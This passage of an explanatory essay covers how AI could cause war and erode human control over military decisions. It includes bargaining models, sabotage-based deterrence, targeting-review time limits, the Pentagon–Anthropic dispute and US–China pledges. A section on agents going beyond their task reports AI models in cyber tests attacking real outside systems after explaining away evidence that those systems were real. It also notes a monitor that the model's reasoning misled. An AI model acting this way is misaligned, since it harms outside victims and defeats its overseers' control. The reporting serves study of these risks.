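One reason for war is private information. Each side knows more than the other about its own forces and resolve, and has a reason to exaggerate them. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same planes over military parades more than once to make its air force look larger. In the earlier example, no deal could satisfy both Arda and Belmar because they disagreed about who would win. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, expects AI to make such disagreements more common, because satellites can show the size of a data centre but not how capable the models inside it are.

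The other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side is hiding anything. It arises when one state is about to become much stronger. To keep the peace, that state would have to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody could make it keep the promise. Robert Powell's 2006 work is the standard demonstration, as Patell and Guest note in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026).

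### A preventive war in numbers

Suppose Arda and Belmar dispute control of the strait between them, which is worth 1 today and a further 9 over all later years. Arda has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war now. Belmar is building an AI system that will cut that chance to 20 per cent. A war reduces Arda's payoff by *c* whenever it happens, and the winner keeps the strait for good.

If Arda attacks now, it expects 10 × 0.6 − *c*, or 6 − *c*. If it waits, Belmar can give it at most the whole of today's prize, worth 1. Later, Belmar has to offer only what Arda could expect from fighting then, which is 9 × 0.2 − *c*, or 1.8 − *c*, and nothing if that figure is negative. Waiting therefore yields at most 1 plus the larger of 0 and 1.8 − *c*.

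| Arda's later chance of winning | Cost of war to Arda | Attack now | Wait (at most) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.3 | Attack |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | 1 | Attack |
| 20% | 8 | −2 | 1 | Wait |
| 57% | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.63 | Wait |

Both sides could do better with a deal than with the war in the top row. If Belmar also loses 0.5 by fighting, it expects 10 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 3.5 from the war, so both would prefer any deal that gave Arda between 5.5 and 6.5 of the total. But Belmar can hand over only 1 today, so Arda would have to trust it to hand over at least another 4.5 later, when Belmar will have no reason to give more than 1.3.

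If Arda's chance of winning would later fall to 20 per cent, attacking now is better whenever its losses from fighting would be below 5, half of everything at stake. If those losses would be only 0.5, even a fall from 60 to 55 per cent is enough to make attacking better, because nine-tenths of the strait's value lies in the future. If the strait were instead worth 1 now and only 1 later, Arda would expect 0.7 from attacking and at least 1 from waiting.

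The example assumes that both governments know all these numbers, although real governments would have to guess every one. It also assumes that they can divide the prize, that one war settles the matter permanently, and that no ally intervenes. Finally, it assumes that Arda cares only about the average result and that losing the strait is the worst that can happen to it if it waits.

### Gradual and abrupt gains

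Pruet and colleagues describe a similar choice facing two nations, one ahead in AI and the other permanently behind. The leader can keep racing or agree to keep rough parity. The other nation can try to cripple the leader's AI or wait.

If AI improves gradually as resources grow, the nation that is behind would lose by attacking and could tolerate the results of waiting. If AI suddenly gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting could harm the nation that is behind more than attacking would. In both cases the leader wants to stay ahead, because it would benefit from AI even without military rivals.

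Likewise, Arda has no reason to start a war over a fall to 57 per cent, but it does over a fall to 20 per cent. If the fall to 20 per cent were gradual, Belmar could compensate Arda each year for that year's small loss instead of making one enormous promise. Arda would also have time to build its own AI. Being "permanently behind" is a strong assumption when the cost of reaching a given level of AI is falling as quickly as it is now. If Arda expects to catch up in three years, it has much less to fear from waiting.

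A country could have reason to attack even if it isn't behind in AI. According to a RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI, a state can be expected to attack preventively when it foresees a large shift in power that will leave it vulnerable to a hostile rival, and believes that force is a cost-effective way to stop the shift. This could apply to China if an American company pulled ahead, or to the United States, the stronger military power, if a Chinese laboratory made a surprise breakthrough.

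### How likely is a decisive advantage?

Delaney applies the commitment problem to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The first country to build it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it get its way in every area of competition and keep doing so indefinitely. By definition, no other country could then punish it for breaking its earlier promises. Other countries therefore have a reason to fight before it gets there, even if they would happily accept a superintelligent rival that was certain to share the benefits. (Delaney calls this "pre-emptive" war, though strategists usually reserve that term for an attack on an enemy believed to be about to strike.)

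The argument depends on how likely such an advantage is. Delaney puts the chance at more than 50 per cent if one country builds superintelligence alone. A reader who had also studied the question replied that the chance was less than 10 per cent, because destroying a rival's ability to retaliate would be so hard. Another reader expected superintelligence to look like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that spread too slowly to alarm anyone.

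In the example, that disagreement could decide whether Arda attacks. Suppose war costs 4 and Arda isn't sure that Belmar's AI will work. Arda's later chance of winning falls to 20 per cent if the AI works and stays at 60 per cent if it fails. Attacking is better only if Arda thinks the AI has more than about a 29 per cent chance of working. Arda would attack if it accepted Delaney's estimate and wait if it accepted the reader's.

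Fearon himself is sceptical in his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that nobody could realistically test a disarming nuclear strike, and that a defender could respond with decoys, random movements, computers cut off from outside networks, or other ways to deliver its weapons. He also argues that even a country made vastly richer by AGI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI could help small groups build biological or chemical weapons.

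If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country that falls behind in AI can still protect its independence, so it has less reason to attack. But Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same collection, points out that governments act on what they believe. A belief that a rival is about to escape nuclear retaliation could cause an attack even if it is false.

How much a government values its own survival also matters. In the example, Arda prefers to wait when war costs 8, because at worst it later ends up with nothing. Patell and Guest consider a government that fears the United States would use AI to destroy it as an independent state, which they call "trampling". If being at Belmar's mercy is worth −4 to Arda instead of 0, waiting yields −3, and that war becomes the better choice at −2. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that leaders might risk nuclear war to prevent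 a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States risked one in the Cuban missile crisis. It suggests this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an accelerating pace.

The same paper gives two reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have some experience of it, and an attack might not eliminate a rival's AI programme. The first reason is weaker, because the NSA's reported reaction to the cryptography discoveries suggests that at least one security agency already takes new AI capabilities seriously. An attack that destroys data centres but leaves the researchers, the designs and copies of the model might delay the rival by only a year or two, and it would give the rival a reason to retaliate.

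RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AGI could make leaders more or less willing to start a war. Some might attack because they can't rule out the worst outcome, while others might refuse to take a huge risk to counter a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that fear of attack could keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), countries would not make an aggressive bid to dominate AI because they would expect rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.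 They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the threats range from covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes, which are the proposal's last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds tampering with a rival's model and destroying the rival's chip supply chain.

In terms of the bargaining theory, MAIM is a way to enforce a promise. Arda could believe Belmar's pledge not to build superintelligence if Arda could wreck the project whenever Belmar broke the pledge. This works only if Arda discovers the project in time, recognises what it is, and can attack it without starting a larger war, and all three conditions are in doubt.

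**Detection.** *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work. Pruet and colleagues say it is an open question whether AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing visible from outside. Spies might help, but a government that relied on one or two could lose its view of the project without warning.

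**Thresholds.** A bid for AI dominance is harder to recognise than a missile launch. A new data centre might serve ordinary customers, train a superintelligent model, or do each at different times. Suppose each of two governments has a 5 per cent chance a year of mistaking the other's ordinary work for a bid. The chance that at least one of them makes that mistake within ten years is about 64 per cent. Under MAIM, the mistake could lead to an attack.

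The victim of sabotage might repair the damage and retaliate. Sabotage is safest when the victim can't prove who did it, but a country that can hide its role has less reason to fear punishment, so it may sabotage more freely. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if better surveillance and cyber defence made sabotage ineffective, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

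The historical precedents give MAIM limited support. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of these was mutual. Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, and neither Iran nor North Korea could have done comparable damage to the American nuclear programme. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but that happened during a war that had already begun, so it doesn't show how a country at peace would respond.

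Other writers want to make the transition to advanced AI less frightening instead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. In the example, these measures would raise Arda's later chance of winning. If good defences kept that chance at 57 per cent, Arda would have no reason to attack, whatever Belmar built.

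### Could a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues that faster AI development could make war less likely, though most writers on this subject want it to slow down. In her view, the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are to building it. The longer that period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other.

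Kreps also expects AGI itself to help once it exists, because it could forecast the economic effects of sanctions or the consequences of a blockade at home and abroad. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might agree more often about where a crisis was heading. For this to work, governments would need to see rivals' test results and the scale of their computing, though not their code. Kreps concedes that a government could put itself at a disadvantage by sharing this information if its rival did not.

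In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that the danger is the speed of the race. He says that companies already cut corners on safety to keep up with each other, and that a government that thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel compelled to strike first. Brundage also expects much faster progress than Kreps, who assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

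Kreps's proposal would reduce the risk of war caused by private information, but Arda and Belmar fight even though they already know everything about each other. Openness could even make war more likely by proving to Arda that Belmar is about to pull ahead. Faster development would shorten the uncertain period that worries Kreps, but it could also make a gradual shift in power abrupt. Kreps's argument is strongest if several countries reach AGI at about the same time, because then no country's position suddenly collapses.

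### What could a rising power promise?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't trample them. The usual methods give a government something to lose if it breaks a promise. A president who publicly pledges to respect other countries' sovereignty, for example, risks a loss of reputation by breaking that pledge.

A decisive advantage would weaken such pledges in two ways. First, the gains from breaking the promise might far outweigh any loss of reputation, especially if other countries could no longer do much about it, and American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary. Second, a rival might trust the current president but not the next one, or might expect anyone with that much power to become more aggressive.

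Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make trampling difficult or impossible. Developers might write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour. Delaney similarly suggests an AI system that refuses to help its own government disempower other nations. A rival would still need some way to check that the government was using a model with those rules, and that nobody could remove them later.

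Even partial reassurance can work, however. To fear trampling, a rival has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, and that it would use it. Suppose Arda puts the chances of these for Belmar at 50, 80 and 90 per cent. Their product is 36 per cent, which is above the 29 per cent at which Arda would attack in the earlier example. If Belmar's assurances reduced the last figure from 90 to 60 per cent, the product would fall to 24 per cent and Arda would wait.

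Shared danger might also make cooperation easier. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race and includes risks that threaten everyone, such as misuse or AI that escapes control. When those risks build up as the race goes on, rivals may have reason to work together to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

### Six ways AI could lead to war

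Fear of decline is only one possible motive. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, examines six hypotheses. According to a summary by RAND, it concludes that AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly in any of the six ways.

| Hypothesis | How AI would contribute | What else would have to happen |
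|---|---|---|
| New opportunities | A state gains a large advantage and sees a chance to attack | The advantage protects it from unacceptable retaliation |
| Preventive war | A state fears a rival's growing power | The expected decline is large and sudden, and an attack could stop it |
| Cheaper war | Fighting costs fewer lives and less money | The savings help the attacker more than the defender |
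| Unrest at home | Economic upheaval threatens a leader, who looks for a foreign enemy | The leader expects a war to help and can persuade others to fight it |
| Accidents | A system attacks without orders or escapes control | The other side responds before anyone can explain |
| Bad advice | A decision-support system misleads leaders or pushes them towards force | Nobody corrects the advice in time |

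Burdette and colleagues base their confidence on restraints that have worked before. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight give governments ways to correct mistakes. This is a good argument against most of the hypotheses, but a weaker one against the first two, because a decisive advantage would matter precisely if it removed the fear of nuclear retaliation. Patell and Guest place Burdette and colleagues' work at the low end of published views on how likely a preventive war over AI is, and *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end.

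Reducing the losses from war can be dangerous even if it doesn't make anyone more aggressive, because it leaves less room for error in bargaining. In the earlier dispute over territory worth 100, Arda has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If each side is slightly too optimistic, Arda might put its chance at 63 per cent while Belmar puts Arda's chance at 57. If each expects war to cause it losses worth 10, Arda will accept 53 or more and Belmar will give up as much as 67, so they can easily make a deal. If drones cut those losses to 2 each, Arda wants at least 61 and Belmar will concede at most 59, so the same small disagreement rules out a peaceful settlement. In practice, cheap drones may help the defender as much as the attacker, and a war that begins with machines can still kill people later.

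Unrest at home could tempt a leader to start a war if the leader would gain personally from it. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* notes that a leader who gets the benefits of a war but bears none of the losses may choose one that is bad for the country. In the preventive-war example, suppose the losses from war would be 8 for Arda but only 3 for its president. Waiting is better for the country, which expects 1 from waiting and −2 from attacking, but the president expects 1 from waiting and 3 from attacking.

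Mass unemployment caused by AI could put many governments under domestic pressure at the same time, and some might start a war to distract the public. Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during an economic crisis and protests against their government, and the invasion was popular at first. But Britain retook the islands within three months, and the head of the junta lost power days later. Leaders who remember that outcome may look for a safer distraction.

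## How can people lose control of military decisions without choosing to?

People can lose control of military decisions without anyone choosing to give it up, even while the chain of command stays the same on paper. For example, an officer can keep approving every strike long after the approval no longer affects what happens.

### What an officer needs in order to say no

Effective human control requires the information, time and authority described earlier, as well as a person who understands the system well enough to know when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose an officer in Arda must approve every target that a decision-support system recommends. The screen shows a building, the label "weapons store" and a score of 94 per cent, but it doesn't show that the satellite picture is two years old, so the officer lacks information. Even with a recent picture, the officer would lack time if the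 next recommendation arrived in 15 seconds.

An officer who has the facts and the time may still misunderstand the score. The officer may think it means that 94 out of 100 such buildings are weapons stores, when it only measures how closely this building resembles the software's training examples. Officers can also lose their authority over the decision in practice. If they must explain every refusal to a superior in writing but don't have to explain approvals, a tired officer will approve the doubtful cases.

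In all these cases, the log records that a person approved the strike. An inspector can learn little from the approval rate about whether that person checked the software's recommendations. If the software is right 99 times in 100, a careful officer who catches the error approves 99 per cent of them, and an officer who never looks approves 100 per cent. To distinguish the two, the inspector would have to find out whether the officer approved the wrong recommendation.

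Leaders may also give up control willingly. Erskine and Miller argue that language models imitate deliberation so well that people credit them with judgement, and may then treat them as if they could take the blame for a decision. They also deny that the models reason, which is disputed, but their concern applies whenever leaders trust a model more than they should, whether or not it reasons.

### 144 seconds for each decision

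Installing faster software without adding staff can make human review less careful, even if nobody orders reviewers to check less. Suppose four people each review recommendations for ten hours a day without breaks. If the software makes 1,000 recommendations a day, they have an average of 144 seconds for each. If it makes 10,000, they have about 14 seconds.

| Recommendations a day | Time for each, with four reviewers | Reviewers needed to spend ten minutes on each |
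|---|---|---|
| 340 (average rate of American strikes on Iran in 2026) | 7 minutes | 6 |
| 1,000 | 144 seconds | 17 |
| 10,000 | 14 seconds | 167 |
| 24,000 (the US Air Force's goal of 1,000 targets an hour) | 6 seconds | 400 |

The four reviewers are hypothetical, and many more people may review a real target. But the averages also overstate the time available, because work arrives in bursts. If half of the 1,000 recommendations came in a single hour with all four reviewers on duty, they would have about 29 seconds for each.

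One remedy is to sort the cases into routine and difficult ones. If reviewers spent five seconds on each of 900 routine recommendations, they would have 23 minutes for each of the other 100. At 10,000 recommendations a day, the same reviewers would have only 99 seconds for each difficult case. If the software does the sorting, the mistakes it rates with the most confidence will be classed as routine and get only five seconds of review.

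The best-known report of such haste is *"Lavender"* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine about Israeli targeting in Gaza. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that marked people as suspected militants. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. Officers reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. A rule like that sets no minimum time for the examination. At 20 seconds each, four reviewers could approve 7,200 targets in ten hours.

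Human control can also cause errors, as it did aboard the USS *Vincennes*. Where a machine already judges better than a person, a hurried reviewer may make the results worse. The case for human control therefore can't rest on accuracy alone. A reviewer may know something the software was never built to consider, such as that a ceasefire began an hour ago, and a government can hold a reviewer responsible.

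### Why each side delegates a little more

A government could hire more reviewers, but competition gives it a reason not to wait for them. Suppose two countries, Arda and Belmar, would each hand 10 per cent of their targeting decisions to machines if they had no rival. Each fears being the slower side, so every year it sets its share at 10 per cent plus four-fifths of its rival's share the year before. Both go from 10 per cent to 18, then to about 24, and eventually level off at 50. Neither government wanted 50 per cent, and both might prefer to return to 10 together.

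Now suppose each government overestimates the other's share of machine-made decisions by a fifth. The shares no longer level off, and after 12 years machines make every decision on both sides. Overestimates are likely because delegation happens inside software that a rival can't inspect. The numbers are invented, though, and a government might become more cautious if it saw its rival's machines make serious mistakes.

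In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't set by law, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may have their funding reviewed. One project is to develop AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, for work ranging from planning campaigns to executing strikes.

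Thirty days is little time to learn how a new model behaves, and models differ widely in how readily they recommend force. The strategy requires monthly reports on how fast projects are moving, but its public text sets no comparable measure of how often operators catch a model's mistakes.

The Pentagon is moving with the same urgency on drones. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo dated 30 November calls for the new command to reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

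Delegation becomes harder to reverse as people lose practice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations. After a few months with AI, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed. If targeting officers lose skill in the same way, they will be less able to take over when they need to, such as when an enemy jams or deceives the software.

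Organisations can notice such a loss and repair it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006 and brought it back about a decade later, partly because it feared an enemy would disable satellite navigation. It had years of peace to do this. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) imagines a loss that would be harder to repair, in which AI models guide several governments' strategies at once and leaders are afraid to take back control because their rivals' models would keep acting at machine speed. Mazarr tested scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and found that even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and doubts that leaders would ever hand over strategy completely.

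Armed forces also have their own strong reasons to want reliable systems. Commanders don't want weapons that shoot down friendly aircraft, and the US military sidelined its Patriot batteries in 2003 because they had done so. But this incentive works best for failures that commanders can see and blame on the machine. It is weaker when a weapon works as intended but its fast, accurate strike frightens an opponent into escalating. Even reliable software can leave people too little time to overrule it.

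### What American policy requires

US policy does not require a person to approve each attack, although many people believe it does, according to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then select and attack targets on its own.

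Whether that amounts to effective control depends on how long the weapon runs and how much can change during that time. A commander has a good idea of what a weapon will hit if it runs for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, but not if it runs for three days near a shipping lane.

The 2023 directive contains safeguards. According to the Department of Defense, weapons must be shown to perform reliably under realistic conditions, and the people who use them must follow the law of war. But the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists several exclusions, including cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. Software that picks targets for a person to approve may not count as a weapon, even though it can determine more about an attack than the missile does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking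 it as a weapon system.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Regular reviews could close gaps like these, but they could also loosen the rules a little each year. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rushed revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to use their judgement.

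### The dispute over Claude

While the rules for weapons were under revision, the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed who should set the limits for AI models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which it said Claude couldn't yet carry out reliably.

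At a meeting on 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use an emergency law to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems. Anthropic refused and received the label. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

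In August the district court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, but that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. But in September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate supply chain risk label, issued under a different law. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would.

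The Pentagon and Anthropic can both claim to be defending human control. The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them answer for military decisions, so a company should have no veto over lawful ones. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and was describing what its product could safely do.

Less was at stake in practice than the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests. Anthropic's restrictions on military use existed only in the contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Horowitz says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of language models, and that those limits are one reason the Pentagon wasn't putting the models in autonomous weapons anyway.

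The January strategy orders officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Once the clause is in a contract, the supplier's doubts about a model's reliability no longer restrict how the military may use it. The remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own policy, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policy. Competition has also weakened the companies' own limits. Erskine and Miller note that OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, while keeping one on weapons, and that in February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

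### When an AI agent goes beyond its task

People can also lose control when an AI agent does something its operators never intended. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told to attack a fictional target and that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Some wrote that the systems they reached were simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise.

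In July Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, to varying degrees, by explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real and by continuing the task when that could do harm. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of it with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. An internal research model stopped by itself once it identified its surroundings as real, but it continued in most reruns.

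OpenAI disclosed a similar case on 21 July, in which several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was deliberately given internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

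In these incidents, Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they did. Biddle compares the incidents to a guided missile that veers off course after people have launched it. In a simulated version of the worst case, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

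Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack and extra safeguards are running. But a military cyber unit would tell the model to attack and would probably want it without the safeguards that block attacks, which are the conditions of the tests. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover cyber operations. Supervision by other software might not be enough either. One type of monitor that Anthropic tried afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

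### How another government might read the intrusion

Suppose an AI model that a company in Arda is testing breaks into the network of a port in Belmar. Belmar's analysts see a skilled intruder working for many hours from the computers of the company, which supplies Arda's armed forces. The intrusion could be a test gone wrong or preparation for an attack. The analysts would probably call the company in calm times, but in a crisis they might put the chance of a hostile operation at one in three.

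An explanation from Arda would barely change that estimate. The claim that an AI mistook the port for a simulation might be true, but Arda could also use it to hide a deliberate attack. If Arda would certainly make this claim after a real accident, and nine times in ten after a deliberate attack, hearing it lowers Belmar's estimate of the probability that the attack was deliberate only from 33 to 31 per cent.

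The company might not know what its model had done. Anthropic didn't discover its fourth incident until August, though it happened in January. If Belmar had asked about it in February, the company could have honestly denied it, then had to retract the denial months later. Detailed records would help more than an apology. Anthropic published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, and a log of hours of work is harder to fake, particularly if the victim can compare it with its own records.

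War still seems unlikely to start this way. States constantly break into each other's networks, and the targets very rarely respond with force. The danger would be greater if an agent damaged a system instead of only entering it, or reached a network that also carried missile warnings.

### When institutions stop needing people

A slower loss of control could happen even if every AI system did what its user wanted. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over this work, institutions lose a reason to respond to what people want, even if elections and laws stay the same. The effects could reinforce each other, because companies that need few workers would still have money to influence governments.

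Automation can remove soldiers who might refuse an order. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Suppose an order has to pass through 30 people, any of whom could stop it, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that somebody stops it is 79 per cent. If automation leaves only three people in the chain, that chance falls to 14 per cent. In practice, refusals spread from one person to another, which makes a large force even harder to command against its will.

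People can lose control of military decisions without any minister planning it. Each time AI replaces a crew or a staff officer, it may save money and lives, but no budget records the loss of someone who could have refused an order. Annett and Giordano already see the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI as a shift in who holds decision-making authority.

The historical evidence for the argument is mixed. Political scientists have long suspected that governments that rely on oil revenue listen less to their citizens because they need less tax from them. But Norway, which had built strong institutions before it grew rich on oil, remained a democracy. The United States kept holding elections after it ended conscription in 1973, although it still depends on more than a million volunteers and on the taxes that pay them.

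People might also use AI to protect their influence. A legislator with a capable model could check a military budget that would once have taken a large staff to review. Voters could also support taxing automated companies and sharing the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such measures would hold if human work lost most of its economic value, because the same competition that drives delegation in war would put countries that kept people in costly roles at a disadvantage. Their argument depends on AI becoming better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, including soldiering and governing, and on governments failing to act while they still need their citizens.

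## What have governments agreed, and what would it prevent?

If two rivals both promised to keep people in costly military roles and honored that promise, neither would fall behind the other as a result. Governments have made several pledges about military AI since 2023, but none of the main ones is a binding treaty, and the evidence for the newest comes largely from one official's description of a meeting.

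### What the pledges say

| Pledge | Main commitment | Who made it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Test military AI, train its users and be able to switch it off | More than 50 states, including the United States but not China or Russia | Written and voluntary |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | United States and China | Written and non-binding |
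| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Exchange views on AI and communicate about incidents | United States and China | Written, with no means of enforcement |
| Trump–Xi talks, November 2026 | Involve people in military decisions that use AI | United States and China | Described by an American official |

The United States launched the Political Declaration in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. The promises made by states that endorse it include training people to understand an AI system's limits and guarding against automation bias. The February draft also recommended a person in the loop for all nuclear decisions, but the November text omits that recommendation. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* nonetheless describes the declaration as voluntary guidelines that include it.

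In a 2024 statement, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House wording, quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The statement covers only that decision, not the AI summaries that might inform it. Some later accounts describe a much broader pledge. For example, Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes an agreement to prohibit AI control of autonomous weapons, which is not in the White House's wording.

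American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 (Sun, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*). More than two years then passed without another round, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents.

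*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical except for one term. The American version refers to "SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese version refers to "AI incidents". If American officials took "SI" to mean only the most advanced models, the two sides could disagree about which incidents to report. In both versions, the sentence that creates the channel doesn't define "incident" or specify who would answer a call.

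After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a longer quotation, which adds that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first rule would cover every military decision that uses AI, while the second would cover only major actions, so a ship's gun that automatically fires at a missile might break only the first.

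Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. China said in more general terms that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

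### The United Nations, A Coruña and Manchester

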